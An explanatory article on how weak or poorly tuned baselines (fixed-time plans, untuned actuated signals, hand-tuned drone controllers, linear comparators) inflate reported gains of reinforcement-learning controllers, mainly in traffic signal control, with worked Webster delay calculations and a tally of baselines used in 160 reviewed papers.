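# Weak baselines in claims that learned controllers beat traditional ones in critical systems

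## Traditional controllers, learned controllers and what makes a baseline weak

A controller is a device or program that turns measurements of a system into commands for it. Examples are the cabinet that times the lights at a road junction and the software that opens a heating valve. Traditionally, engineers write a controller's decision rules by hand or derive them from equations. Over the past decade, many researchers have instead tried learned controllers, whose rules come from training on data or simulation, mostly by reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error. Papers on learned controllers usually report a percentage improvement over another controller, the baseline, so the percentage depends on the baseline as well as the new method.

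In a typical recent study, *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) trained an RL controller to set the length of each green light at a four-leg junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road. The junction was simulated, with demand taken from the road's own sensors. Vehicles stood still for an average of 27.22 seconds under the learned controller, 50.69 seconds under a plan with constant green times, and 41.52 seconds under a simple rule that lengthens the green when the queue is longer. The learned controller therefore cut delay by 46% compared with the constant plan and by 34% compared with the queue rule. Both percentages are correct, but they mean little unless the reader knows the baseline. Neither baseline is one of the more capable conventional systems that many cities run at such junctions. Alsaqabi nonetheless judges the approach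 suitable for real-world deployment. This is a readiness claim, which is an open or implied statement that a controller is good enough to run a real system.

Claims that a controller is ready for use matter most in critical systems, where a failure can injure people or interrupt an essential service. These systems include power grids, waterworks and chemical plants. They also include traffic signals, because a green light that is too short can lead to more rear-end crashes and endanger pedestrians, as the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) says in its *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*. Comfort control in a house is less critical, since a bad decision usually means a cold room or a higher bill. It still supplies much of the evidence on learned control, because researchers can experiment on it cheaply and at little risk.

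### Traffic signals, from preset plans to adaptive systems

Signal engineers divide a junction's operation into phases, each giving green to a set of movements that do not conflict. A full run through the phases is a cycle, the division of green time among them is the split, and the delay between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at the next is the offset.

Fixed-time control repeats a preset plan whatever the traffic. It needs no detectors and, by FHWA's account, little training to set up and maintain. The work lies in counting traffic and calculating the plan. The classic method is Webster's formula, which Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, give in this simple form:

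cycle length = (phases × seconds lost per phase) ÷ (1 − *V* ÷ *S*)

Here *V* is the hourly traffic in the busiest lane of each phase, added up over the phases, and *S* is the number of vehicles per hour that one lane can discharge on green. With four phases, 4 seconds lost in each, *V* at 1,200 and *S* at 1,800, the cycle is 48 seconds. Raising *V* by a quarter, to 1,500, doubles the cycle to 96 seconds, so a single plan cannot suit both rush hour and midnight. Most fixed-time signals therefore switch between several plans over the day, as FHWA notes elsewhere.

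Actuated control uses vehicle detectors, often wire loops in the road surface, to extend or end a green light. The green lasts for a minimum time, continues while vehicles follow one another closely enough, and ends at a maximum time even if vehicles are still coming. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on learned signals, gives its actuated baseline these three settings. With a minimum of 7 seconds, a permitted gap of 3 seconds and a maximum of 40 seconds, a green ends at second 21 if its last vehicle crosses the detector at second 18. A fully actuated junction has detectors for every movement and can skip a phase when nobody is waiting for it, while a semi-actuated junction has detectors only for the minor movements. The detectors make actuated control more expensive to install and maintain than fixed-time control.

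For every movement through a junction, a max pressure controller subtracts the queue downstream from the queue upstream, and it gives green to the phase with the largest total difference. Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting to go west with 3 queuing on the road beyond, while 15 are waiting to go north with 11 beyond. The northbound queue is longer, but the westbound traffic gets green because its pressure is 9, against 4 for the northbound traffic. The northbound vehicles would have had little room to move into. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to radio networks and lists its assumptions about roads. Varaiya's 2013 proof that the rule maximises throughput treats queues as taking up no space, gives each turning movement its own queue and holds the proportions of turning traffic constant. Real roads fill up, and vehicles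 turning different ways share lanes. Max pressure needs no forecast or central computer, but it needs queue lengths, which are harder to measure than the number of passing vehicles.

Adaptive control keeps re-optimising the timings from measured traffic. SCOOT, a British system, coordinates the signals of a whole district. The original report, TRL's *SCOOT* (1981), describes its method as frequent small adjustments to match the latest traffic. *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a leaflet from DETR, then the British transport ministry, explains how the system makes them. Detectors at the upstream end of each road feed a model that predicts delays and stops. SCOOT can move each change of phase by 1 to 4 seconds and, once per cycle, shift a junction's offset by 4 seconds. Every five minutes or less, it reviews the district's cycle length, aiming to keep the busiest junction at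 90% of capacity. The authority pays for detectors on every road and for calibrating the model against traffic on the street.

SCATS, developed in Sydney, also adjusts splits, offsets and cycle length. Its detectors count vehicles and measure traffic density, and according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*, they report to a central computer at the end of every green. Its owner says in SCATS's *Who We Are* that more than 65,000 intersections use the system.

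Papers on learned control sometimes describe these systems inaccurately. Zheng and colleagues write that SCATS and SCOOT choose from manually designed signal plans, but that describes SCOOT's predecessors better than SCOOT itself. According to DETR, those earlier systems picked plans from a library and the frequent plan changes disrupted traffic, so British researchers designed SCOOT to adjust signal timings in small steps. A reader who thinks SCOOT selects from such plans will underestimate the baseline a learned controller has to beat.

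For an isolated junction, the British counterpart is MOVA, a good conventional controller that counties buy routinely. It generally uses two detectors per lane on each approach and chooses green times that minimise delay and stops. When an approach has more traffic than it can clear, MOVA switches to getting as many vehicles through as possible. The Highways Agency's *All Purpose Trunk Roads MOVA System of Traffic Control at Signals* (1991) reports an average of 13% less delay than with ordinary vehicle actuation. Peirce and Webb's *Microprocessor optimised vehicle actuation MOVA 20 site trial* confirmed that figure on 20 production units. The 1991 standard also made MOVA compulsory at new trunk-road signals and called the extra equipment cost marginal. According to its developer's page, TRL Software's *MOVA*, about half of the British junctions that could have MOVA are thought to have it.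 West Sussex County Council's *Traffic Signals Design Standards* name it as the preferred method, with plain vehicle actuation as a fallback.

### Schedules, PID and predictive control in buildings and plant

Many buildings are heated on a timed schedule, which starts the heating before people arrive and holds one target temperature while they are there and another at night. Rule-based control, the usual practice in buildings, adds written conditions, such as having the boiler send out hotter water when the outdoor temperature drops below 5 degrees. It needs thermostats, perhaps an outdoor sensor, and some hours of a technician's time. Someone also has to revise the rules when the building's use changes.

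Industrial plants use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control to hold a single quantity, such as a temperature, pressure, flow or level, at its target. If a tank should be at 80 degrees but is at 76, the proportional term opens the steam valve in response to the 4-degree shortfall. The integral term opens it further the longer the shortfall lasts, and the derivative term eases it back when the temperature is climbing fast. An engineer chooses a weight, or gain, for each term. The loop responds slowly if the gains are low and swings around the target if they are high. A basic loop needs only one sensor, one valve and no model of the plant, so PID is cheap. But it reacts to errors and doesn't use information about the future, such as a weather forecast or tomorrow's electricity price.

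Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to optimise a plan over a forecast horizon, applies the first step and then plans again. In an office, an MPC controller might take the weather forecast, expected occupancy and electricity prices for the next 24 hours, and compute the cheapest heating plan that keeps every room within its comfort limits. It carries out the first fifteen minutes of that plan, measures the temperatures again and computes a new plan. It can therefore warm the building before an expensive hour, which a schedule does only if someone has programmed it to. The main expense is that engineers have to build the model, fit it to data and keep it up to date. The controller's performance depends on how well they do this, so two MPC controllers may perform very differently.

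Traffic engineering also uses predictive control. Al Asif and colleagues describe two systems, OPAC and RHODES, that optimise signal timings over a moving horizon from predicted arrivals, and the review *Traffic Signal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists model predictive control (MPC) among the model-based forms of adaptive control. The weak point of these methods is the forecast, which becomes less reliable as the horizon or the road network grows.

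### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

RL replaces the engineer's rule with a policy, a function that maps the controller's measurements to its actions. Designers define the task by choosing the state, which is the information the policy receives, the actions it may command, and the reward, which is a number that scores the result. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time, usually counting later rewards less than earlier ones.

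Zheng and colleagues use a very simple formulation for a junction. The state is the number of vehicles on each lane and the current signal phase. The action is to keep that phase or move to the next. The reward is minus the total queue length, so 20 queuing vehicles give a reward of −20. They show that, for a given set of vehicles in a simplified junction, the policy with the shortest average queue also has the shortest average travel time.

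Training nearly always takes place in a simulator, because an untrained policy acts almost at random and would jam a real street. The policy picks an action, the simulator moves the traffic forward and returns a new state and a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that lead to higher rewards become more likely. Alsaqabi's controller trained for 500,000 such steps, in episodes of one simulated day. Alsaqabi then froze the policy and tested it in the same simulator, with the queue discharge rate left at the software's default. A policy can closely fit details like this rate, which may be different at the real junction.

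Designing the reward is a form of tuning, and a poor design can make a learned controller perform worse than a fixed plan. Alsaqabi's reward combined the number of vehicles served with penalties for queues and waiting. Without the penalties, the learned controller's delay averaged 76.61 seconds per vehicle across three levels of demand, compared with 49.11 seconds for the fixed plan. This is poor evidence that RL is inferior to fixed-time control, just as a PID loop with careless gains or a signal with an old timing plan is poor evidence about conventional control.

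### Weak baselines and strong ones

A strong baseline is a competent conventional controller that has been tuned about as much as the learned one and works with the same information, actions and constraints. A weak baseline is clearly worse than the best conventional controller that would be practical on the same system with the same sensors and limits. For example, if a junction has no detectors and its owner cannot install any, a good fixed-time plan may be the strongest baseline. But if the learned controller depends on detectors, the baseline may use them too.

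A baseline can be weak because it belongs to the wrong class of controller. FHWA recommends fixed-time control for closely spaced junctions with steady traffic and calls it inefficient at isolated junctions where vehicles arrive at random. Alsaqabi's simulated junction is isolated, has sensors and receives random arrivals, so fixed-time control was the wrong class of baseline for it. But a better class does not guarantee a better baseline. In one test in *LightSim* (2026), a paper on a fast traffic simulator, max pressure produced a delay of 1.09 seconds, compared with 0.67 for fixed-time control. On a simulated main road in the same paper, max pressure ranked first among the conventional controllers.

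Poor tuning is harder to spot, because the baseline can still be a suitable type of controller. Alsaqabi says the fixed plan has constant green durations but not how they were chosen. The queue rule got fairer treatment, because its one free parameter came from a search over the full test day. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) goes further and uses Synchro, a standard engineering program, to optimise the timings of a fully actuated baseline for every demand pattern in the test. Even a well-tuned plan becomes less effective as traffic changes, by about 3% a year according to DETR, which therefore estimates SCOOT's saving at 12% against up-to-date settings but 20% against a typical fixed-time system.

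The label "actuated" covers different controllers in different papers, so reported gains over "actuated control" are measured against different baselines. Alsaqabi's actuated controller sets the length of a green in proportion to the queue, between 15 and 60 seconds, so that 10 standing vehicles get 24 seconds. The usual method instead ends the green when it detects a gap in the traffic. *SIGMA* also uses the gap, but then picks the next phase by pressure, which ordinary actuated signals do not do.

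A baseline can also be weak because it has less information than the learned controller. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that traditional signals rely on loop detectors, which register only passing vehicles, whereas cameras can show how many vehicles are waiting and where. If a learned controller with cameras beats a conventional one with loops, the improvement may come from the cameras. The Kuwait study has a small imbalance of this kind, because the learned controller receives the queue and the accumulated waiting time on every lane, while the queue rule uses only the queue on the approaches that have green.

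The clearest analysis of tuning and information comes from research on drones. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) examined studies in which RL had outperformed geometric control, a conventional method that computes thrust and rotation from the physics of flight. The RL controllers had trained on a precise objective and, in one of the studies, on the kind of flight paths they had to follow. The conventional controllers typically had gains set by hand while the drone hovered, and several lacked the standard terms that use the upcoming path. Some came straight from the firmware of a commercial drone. When Kunapuli and colleagues gave both sides the same objective, flight paths and view of the path ahead, most of RL's advantage disappeared, although RL stayed better at fast manoeuvres such as catching a ball. None of these mistakes is specific to flying, so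 they could also affect comparisons in other systems, such as power stations.

Limits on what a controller may do can also bias a comparison. A learned controller has an advantage if it may choose any phase at any moment while the baseline must run through a fixed cycle, or if it may cut a green to 5 seconds while the baseline must hold it for 15. Alsaqabi and *SIGMA* both avoid this by imposing the same limits on every controller. Even shared limits can hurt one controller more than another. In the Kuwait simulation, the phases follow a fixed order with at least 15 seconds of green each, so no controller can skip an empty phase. According to FHWA, skipping empty phases is one of the main benefits of full actuation.

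The two controllers may also have different objectives. Suppose a building's rules keep every room between 21 and 23 degrees, and a learned controller trained to save energy lets the temperature drift between 19 and 25. The learned controller will use less energy, but so would the old rules with the wider band. A fair test gives both controllers the same objective and comfort limits, or reports energy and comfort together.

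Finally, a study may include only other learned controllers. Such a comparison can show that one training method improves on another, but not that any of them beats conventional control, since every controller in the table might lose to a well-set actuated traffic signal. Kunapuli and colleagues attribute the shortage of comparisons between learned and model-based control in their field partly to the small overlap between the communities that work on them. Wei and colleagues complained in 2019 that most machine-learning work on traffic signals lacked a good comparison with the classic methods.

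### Two questions that one comparison often blurs

The owner of a site wants to know whether the new controller beats the installed one, which is the controller that runs the real site today, however good or bad it is. A researcher, or an owner choosing among several upgrades, wants to know whether learning adds anything to good conventional control. People often use a single percentage to answer both questions.

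A learned controller's measured advantage can vary widely with the baseline. At a hypothetical junction, an old fixed plan might cause 50 seconds of delay per vehicle, a well-tuned actuated controller 32, and a learned controller 30. The learned controller beats the installed plan by 40% and would save each driver 20 seconds. Learning accounts for only 2 of those seconds, because detectors and a standard controller would have saved the other 18. A city that takes the 40% as the contribution of learning may pay for a simulator, training and specialist staff when it needed a signal engineer.

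A single comparison can answer both questions only if the installed controller is strong. Otherwise, the owner's question needs the installed controller with its actual settings as the baseline, and the researcher's question needs a strong conventional controller.

Alsaqabi argues that because adaptive control is virtually absent from the region's junctions, Kuwait's traffic authorities need to know how much they would gain over the fixed-time and actuated control they have now. That is a sensible comparison, but the study's two baselines only approximate the existing control. The study does not link the constant green times to the real junction's settings, and the queue rule is a formula written for the simulation. To answer the researcher's question, the simulation would have needed at least a gap-based actuated controller with optimised settings, and preferably something like MOVA. The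 46% and the 34% are therefore sound measurements of the learned controller against two particular programs, but a city would need further tests to decide what to install.

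## How the choice of baseline changes the size of a reported gain

Most papers on control report a relative gain. If J is a cost, such as seconds of delay per vehicle or kilowatt-hours per day, the relative gain of a new controller over a baseline is

relative gain = (J_base − J_new) ÷ J_base

which is the same as 1 − J_new ÷ J_base. Suppose the new controller always costs 28 seconds of delay. Its gain is zero against a baseline of 28 seconds, 20% against 35 seconds, 50% against 56 seconds and 75% against 112 seconds. The new controller is identical in all four cases, and a bad enough baseline would bring the gain as close to 100% as anyone liked.

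A second measure compares the saving with the amount there was to save:

share captured = (J_base − J_new) ÷ (J_base − J_best)

J_best is the lowest cost that any controller could reach on the same system with the same sensors and limits. Suppose the cost is average delay, and it is 40 seconds with the baseline, 32 with the new controller and 30 with the best possible controller. The relative gain is then 20%, but the share captured is 80%. The two measures agree only when J_best is zero, so relative gain measures progress towards zero delay, which is impossible at a junction where streams of traffic have to take turns.

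The share captured also rises as the baseline worsens. If the learned controller achieves 32 seconds and J_best is 30, the share is 50% against a baseline of 34 seconds and 95% against a baseline of 70. The share is most useful when a study keeps one reference baseline and places every other controller, conventional or learned, on the same scale. Researchers seldom know J_best, but in a simulation they can compute a bound on it by finding the best possible timings with every arrival known in advance, which no real controller could know. An optimistic bound makes the share look smaller. With a baseline of 40 seconds, for example, a bound of 20 seconds instead of 30 would reduce the share from 80% to 40%.

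### One junction and several baselines

With Webster's formulas for fixed-time signals, one can calculate how much a poor baseline adds to a reported gain. For example, a junction might have two phases, each serving one lane where 630 vehicles arrive per hour and 1,800 per hour can leave on green. Each phase then has a flow ratio of 0.35, for a total of Y = 0.7. Changing between phases wastes L = 12 seconds per cycle.

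The University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination* gives Webster's formula for the cycle with the least delay:

best cycle = (1.5L + 5) ÷ (1 − Y) = 23 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 77 seconds

A much shorter cycle loses too much of each hour to phase changes, while a much longer one keeps drivers waiting at red. Zheng and colleagues' simpler formula, L ÷ (1 − Y), would give a 40-second cycle here. That is the shortest cycle that can carry the traffic, and it is right only if vehicles arrive at even intervals. With random arrivals, it leaves no spare green time to clear a queue after a busy minute.

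Rouphail, Tarko and Li, in *Traffic Flow at Signalized Intersections*, set out Webster's formula for the average delay per vehicle. Its two main terms are

delay = c(1 − g/c)² ÷ [2(1 − y)] + x² ÷ [2q(1 − x)]

where c is the cycle, g the effective green for the phase, y its flow ratio, q the arrivals per second and x the fraction of the lane's capacity in use. The first term is the delay that vehicles would suffer if they arrived at an even rate. For a given share of green it grows in a straight line with the cycle, as the University of Idaho's *Traffic Signal Systems Operations and Design* shows. The second term allows for random arrivals, and it becomes very large as x approaches 1.

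With a 77-second cycle, each phase has 32.5 seconds of green. That gives each lane a capacity of 760 vehicles an hour, so x is 0.83. The first term is 19.8 seconds and the second, the random delay, is 11.5, for a total of 31.3 seconds. With a 180-second cycle, each phase has 84 seconds of green and x falls to 0.75, which reduces the random delay to 6.4 seconds. But drivers who arrive at the start of red now wait 96 seconds, so the first term rises to 39.4 and the total to 45.8 seconds. Changing the cycle from 180 to 77 seconds would therefore cut delay by 32% without new equipment.

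The table repeats the calculation for other cycles. The last column assumes a new controller with a delay of 28 seconds.

| Cycle (s) | Capacity in use | Even-arrival delay (s) | Random delay (s) | Total delay (s) | Gain of a 28-second controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 14.8 | 30.7 | 45.5 | 38% |
| 60 | 88% | 16.6 | 17.5 | 34.1 | 18% |
| 77 | 83% | 19.8 | 11.5 | 31.3 | 11% |
| 120 | 78% | 27.9 | 7.8 | 35.7 | 22% |
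| 180 | 75% | 39.4 | 6.4 | 45.8 | 39% |

All five baselines are fixed-time plans for the same traffic, and a paper could describe any of them as "fixed-time control". The 180-second cycle is extreme, since TRL gives 40 to 120 seconds as the typical range. Even within that range, the gain varies from 11% to 38%.

The delays are slightly too high, because Webster's full formula subtracts a third term that he fitted to simulations. Rouphail and colleagues say this correction is typically about 10% of the other two terms, and NPTEL's *Traffic Signal Design* multiplies the sum of those two terms by 0.9. The full formula gives a delay of about 27 seconds for the 77-second cycle and 42 seconds for the 180-second cycle, so retiming would reduce delay by 36% instead of 32%. *Delay at a Fixed Time Traffic Signal—II*, a numerical comparison of several such formulas, found that simplified versions usually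 stay within 10% of the full one when arrivals are purely random. The rest of the example uses only the two main terms.

Webster's formulas do not cover responsive signals, so this comparison assumes a delay of 29 seconds under a well-set actuated controller and 28 seconds under a learned one. The learned controller would then reduce delay by 39% compared with the 180-second plan, 11% compared with the 77-second plan and 3% compared with actuated control. Of the 17.8 seconds it would save compared with the 180-second plan, retiming alone would save 14.5, actuation another 2.3 and learning the last 1.0. If we also assume that the lowest possible delay is 27 seconds, retiming would achieve 77% of the possible reduction, actuated control 89% and the learned controller 95%.

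In simulations, gains have varied similarly with the baseline. For one junction in a Chinese city, Zheng and colleagues reported that travel times under a learned controller were about 40% shorter than with a fixed plan, 12% shorter than with their cycle formula and 10% shorter than with a simple queue-threshold rule.

A plan that was once good can also become a weak baseline if nobody updates it. If traffic at the example junction grows by 10% while the cycle stays at 77 seconds, the delay rises from 31.3 to 45.5 seconds. Most of that increase is unavoidable with a fixed plan, but a new 100-second cycle would cut the delay by 9%, to 41.4 seconds. TRL reports that new plans for 39 sets of signals in Leicester cut peak journey times by about 16% compared with plans that engineers had calculated some six years earlier and since adjusted only by eye. FHWA considers retiming every three to five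 years good practice.

If a signal plan's delay grows by 3% a year, a four-year-old plan has 13% more delay than a fresh one. SCOOT's 12% saving over a fresh plan would then become a 22% saving over the old one (1 − 0.88 ÷ 1.13).

### What good predictive control leaves to gain

A learned controller can gain only as much as the baseline falls short of the optimum. For model predictive control, this shortfall may be small, because MPC and RL are two ways of approximating the same solution. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describe both as methods for Markov decision processes. In such a process, a system in state s receives an action a, incurs a cost l(s, a) and moves at random to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The lowest expected future cost from each state, V*(s), satisfies the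 Bellman equation:

V*(s) = minimum over a of [ l(s, a) + γ × expected V*(s′) ]

The factor γ, at most 1, gives later costs less weight. Given V*, a controller would only have to choose the action that minimises the bracketed expression. Dynamic programming computes V* exactly, but it needs a full model of the system, and the computation required grows very rapidly with the number of state variables.

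MPC uses a model to minimise the cost from the current state over the next N steps plus an estimate of the cost after that, which avoids computing V* everywhere. RL estimates V*, or the best policy directly, from many sampled transitions. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds a single framework for both on dynamic programming, and *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats them as different approximations of one dynamic programming problem. In *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View*, Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner (2022) argue that existing traffic signal control methods can all be written as the same mathematical problem, and that the different vocabularies of the RL and MPC communities make comparison hard.

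If the MPC model is exact and its estimate of the later cost equals V*, the first action it plans is optimal and RL cannot improve on it. Zheng and colleagues found something similar with a much simpler method, a cycle formula that is theoretically optimal when vehicles arrive at a steady rate. In simulations with steady arrivals, the learned controller did almost exactly as well as the formula.

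No controller with the same objective, information and limits can have a lower expected cost than the optimum. Suppose the optimal cost is 100, an MPC controller's cost is 104 and the cost under hand-written rules is 130. The largest possible gain is then 23% over the rules but under 4% over MPC. If a paper reports that RL beat MPC by 20%, the optimum can be at most 80% of that MPC controller's cost. Either the MPC controller's model, horizon, solver or tuning was poor, or the two controllers did not face the same problem, and a careful study would determine which.

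Learned controllers are most likely to beat MPC where MPC's approximations are poor, for example because the system is too complicated to model in a form an optimiser can handle. Reiter and colleagues observe that engineers use MPC where data are scarce but good models exist, whereas RL succeeds where developers can generate plenty of training data. A detailed simulator can supply such data even when it is too slow or irregular for optimisation during operation.

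A poor simulator can hurt a learned controller more than a conventional one. Kunapuli and colleagues tested drone controllers in a simulation with motor dynamics, where the highest possible score was 15. A controller trained by reinforcement learning scored 13.1 if its training simulation included those dynamics and 2.9 if it did not. The conventional controller scored between 12.6 and 12.7 whichever simulation they used to tune it.

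Online optimisation can also require too much computation. Ten junctions with four phases each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations at every decision, and looking two decisions ahead squares that number. Wang and colleagues point out that centralised optimisation quickly becomes intractable for this reason. MPC designers respond by splitting up the network or simplifying the traffic model, both of which reduce performance. RL does most of its computing during training, so the finished controller needs little time for each decision. If each junction learns separately, however, the others change their behaviour as they learn, which violates the assumption of a stable environment that RL's guarantees depend on.

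Long horizons are a third case where RL can have an advantage. When an MPC controller with a six-hour horizon plans at midnight whether to charge a building's cold store, its plan ends before the expensive electricity at three in the afternoon. It will leave the store empty unless its estimate of later costs includes a value for stored cold. RL can learn that value from simulated days, and MPC can then use it as its estimate of later costs. Reiter and colleagues survey a large literature on such combinations. For a system with slow storage, the best conventional baseline may therefore be an MPC controller with a longer horizon, and the best new controller may combine MPC with RL.

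### Comparator classes in learning theory

Theorists who prove how well an algorithm can learn also have to choose a baseline. They usually measure regret:

regret = total cost of the learner − lowest expected total cost in a comparator class

The comparator class is a set of controllers, such as all those that respond in proportion to the error. A proof of low regret means that the learner does nearly as well as the best controller in that set, but it gives no assurance about controllers outside it. The comparator has one advantage over the learner, because it is chosen with knowledge of how the system behaves.

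Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, examine the choice of baseline for one of the simplest control problems. A controller must keep a quantity, such as a room's temperature, close to a target with little effort and within safe limits, without knowing beforehand how strongly the system responds. Earlier proofs compared learning algorithms with the best safe linear controller, which always corrects a fixed fraction of the error. Schiffer and Janson call this potentially a very weak baseline, for two reasons. The same fraction has to keep error and effort low and also keep the system safe, and the controller has to respond equally to errors in either direction, even when one limit is closer to the target than the other.

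Suppose, for example, that a room keeps its temperature unless the controller acts, and that the controller must aim for a temperature between 5 degrees below the target and 1 degree above it. A random disturbance then moves the temperature by up to 2 degrees, so the room can end up 3 degrees too warm. A linear controller corrects the same fraction of every error, so it must correct two thirds of each one to get from 3 degrees back to 1. It therefore also adds 2 degrees when the room is 3 degrees too cold, although the lower limit is far away. A truncated linear controller could correct half of most errors, and more only when needed to stay within the limits. It would still remove 2 degrees when the room is 3 degrees too warm, but would add only 1.5 when the room is 3 degrees too cold.

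Schiffer and Janson's second paper titled *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) uses truncated linear controllers as the baseline. This class includes every safe linear controller and others, so its best member is at least as good as the best safe linear controller.

The stronger comparator matters more than it may seem from the formulas. Earlier work had shown that regret against the linear class grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of time steps. Schiffer and Janson prove a rate of roughly √T against more general classes, if the random disturbances are spread widely enough. Over a million steps, ignoring constant factors, these rates give regrets of 10,000 and 1,000 units of cost. If the best truncated controller has a cost 0.2 units lower per step than the best linear one, the difference over the same period is 200,000 units,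 far more than either regret. A learner could therefore have almost no regret against the linear class and still perform much worse than the best truncated controller.

### How tuning, sensors, demand and reporting add to the gain

*Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019), a half-humorous list of bad practices, includes comparing an optimised model with rivals on their default settings. A traffic signal trial shows how much settings can matter. When TRL's researchers tried SCOOT in the Spon End district of Coventry, journeys through one junction took about 15% longer than under the existing control. SCOOT was giving green to a right-turn filter in every cycle, although few drivers needed it outside the morning peak. After engineers corrected this and adjusted the assumed discharge rates, the deficit fell to about 2%. At another junction, similar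 corrections turned an 11% deficit into a 3% benefit. TRL had reason to look for the fault because it wanted SCOOT to succeed. Someone using SCOOT as the baseline for a new controller would have had less reason to look, and could have counted the effect of the fault as a gain from learning.

A difference in sensors can also change the size of the reported gain. Suppose actuated control produces 31 seconds of delay with loop detectors and 29.5 with cameras, while a learned controller with cameras produces 28. The learned controller's gain is about 10% over actuated control with loop detectors but about 5% over actuated control with cameras, so half of the 3-second saving comes from the cameras.

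The traffic demand chosen for a test can favour either controller. Perfectly regular traffic suits a fixed plan because a responsive controller has nothing to respond to, while sudden surges favour a controller that can react. A test can also reuse the traffic the learned controller trained on. Wang and colleagues warn that a learned policy may make poor decisions in conditions it seldom met in training, where its stability is no longer assured. Zheng and colleagues saw this when they trained a controller on one day's traffic and tested it on the next. A version that no longer updated itself performed well until traffic changed abruptly at about 19:00, after which a jam formed, so a test that stopped at 18:00 would have missed the failure.

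Selective reporting inflates gains even when every measurement is correct. Suppose two controllers are equally good, but chance makes the measured difference between them vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a researcher runs ten independent tests and publishes only the best, the published gain will average about 8 percentage points. Picking the best of ten training runs for the learned controller, while running the baseline only once, inflates the gain in much the same way.

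Authors can also choose the test condition that most favours their controller. In Kunapuli and colleagues' ball-catching task, when the drone had 1.53 seconds to respond, the best learned controller caught every ball and the conventional controller caught 49%. With 1.99 seconds, they caught 99% and 97%. A paper that reported only the first condition would suggest that learning doubles the success rate, when the second shows little difference. The length of the test also affects the result. Kunapuli and colleagues note that short flights emphasise how fast a controller recovers from a disturbance, where RL did better, while long flights emphasise the small error that remains afterwards, where the conventional controller did better.

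The choice of measure also changes the percentage. On Coventry's Foleshill Road, SCOOT shortened journey times by about 5.5%, which TRL converts into a 27% cut in delay. In Glasgow, a 6% cut in journey time corresponded to only a 12% cut in delay. Coventry's signals are farther apart, so delay makes up a smaller part of the journey, and the same time saving is a larger share of the delay. A percentage cut in delay is therefore not comparable with a percentage cut in travel time. TRL's overall estimate of 12% covered all three areas it surveyed, including Spon End, where the original survey found no significant difference. Reporting Foleshill Road alone would have more than doubled that figure.

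These effects multiply. At the assumed junction, actuated control gives 29 seconds of delay and a learned controller gives 28, a true gain of 3%. Suppose that old settings lengthen the baseline's delay by 10%, poorer sensors by another 5% and an unfavourable demand pattern by 5% more. The baseline's delay is then 29 × 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.05, or 35.2 seconds, and the learned controller's 28 seconds is reported as a 20% gain.

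## Which baselines traffic signal studies have used

A few reviews record which baselines researchers have used when testing learned traffic signals. *Reinforcement Learning in Urban Network Traffic Signal Control* (2021), by Noaeen, Naik and colleagues, gives the fullest count, covering 160 peer-reviewed papers published between 1994 and March 2020. They searched mainly in Google Scholar, which returned 2,887 records, and followed references and citations to find more. The search found all 15 relevant papers they had picked by hand beforehand as a check. They included papers without experiments, so the sample does not favour authors who made careful comparisons, but they excluded papers that tested only a single isolated junction. The counts come from the April 2021 preprint, and the journal version appeared in August 2022.

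| What the paper compared its learned controller with | Papers | Share of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Only fixed-time or random control | 27 | 17% |
| Non-learning methods such as actuated or adaptive control, but no RL method | 39 | 24% |
| At least one other RL method, with or without conventional control | 76 | 47% |
| Only variants of the paper's own method | 3 | 2% |
| Nothing, because the paper had no evaluation | 7 | 4% |
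| Not accounted for | 8 | 5% |

The last row is there because the published categories add up to only 152 papers. Noaeen and colleagues say that 150 papers contained a proper evaluation, but the three groups of papers that compared their controller with someone else's add up to 142. They do not explain the difference in the preprint.

Most papers used only one or two comparators: 33% used one, 31% used two, 14% used three, 5% used four and 5% used between five and eight. A study with one comparator can seldom answer both the owner's question and the researcher's.

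Noaeen and colleagues consider fixed-time control good enough for a proof of concept but inadequate for judging how well a method performs. By that standard, at least 17% of the papers relied entirely on an inadequate baseline. The true share could be much higher because the largest group, with 76 papers, combines those that compared their controller only with other learned controllers and those that also included conventional control. If none of the 76 had a conventional baseline better than a fixed plan, only the 39 papers in the second row did, or 24% of the total. If all 76 and the eight missing papers had one, the figure would be 123 papers, or 77%. They do not report where in this range the true figure lies.

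This ambiguity may explain why other authors describe the literature less favourably. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* says that researchers often benchmark RL mainly against fixed-time signals, although actuated control is the prevailing practice on real roads. This is an impression rather than a count, but it is compatible with the table. A paper that tests a new controller against three older learned controllers and one fixed plan is in the group of 76, even though the fixed plan is its only conventional baseline.

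### Isolated junctions

Baselines are probably weaker in studies of isolated junctions. Schneider's *Deep Q-Learning in Traffic Signal Control* reviewed papers up to about 2020 that had applied deep Q-learning, a popular form of RL with neural networks, to single junctions, and found that fixed-time control was the most common baseline. Schneider gives no numbers, so the finding cannot be added to the table. Noaeen and colleagues excluded 112 papers from their review for dealing only with an isolated junction. If half of those papers had compared their controller only with a fixed plan, the share for both groups together would be 83 out of 272, or 31% instead of 17%. Half is only an assumption, used to show how sensitive the overall share is to the excluded papers.

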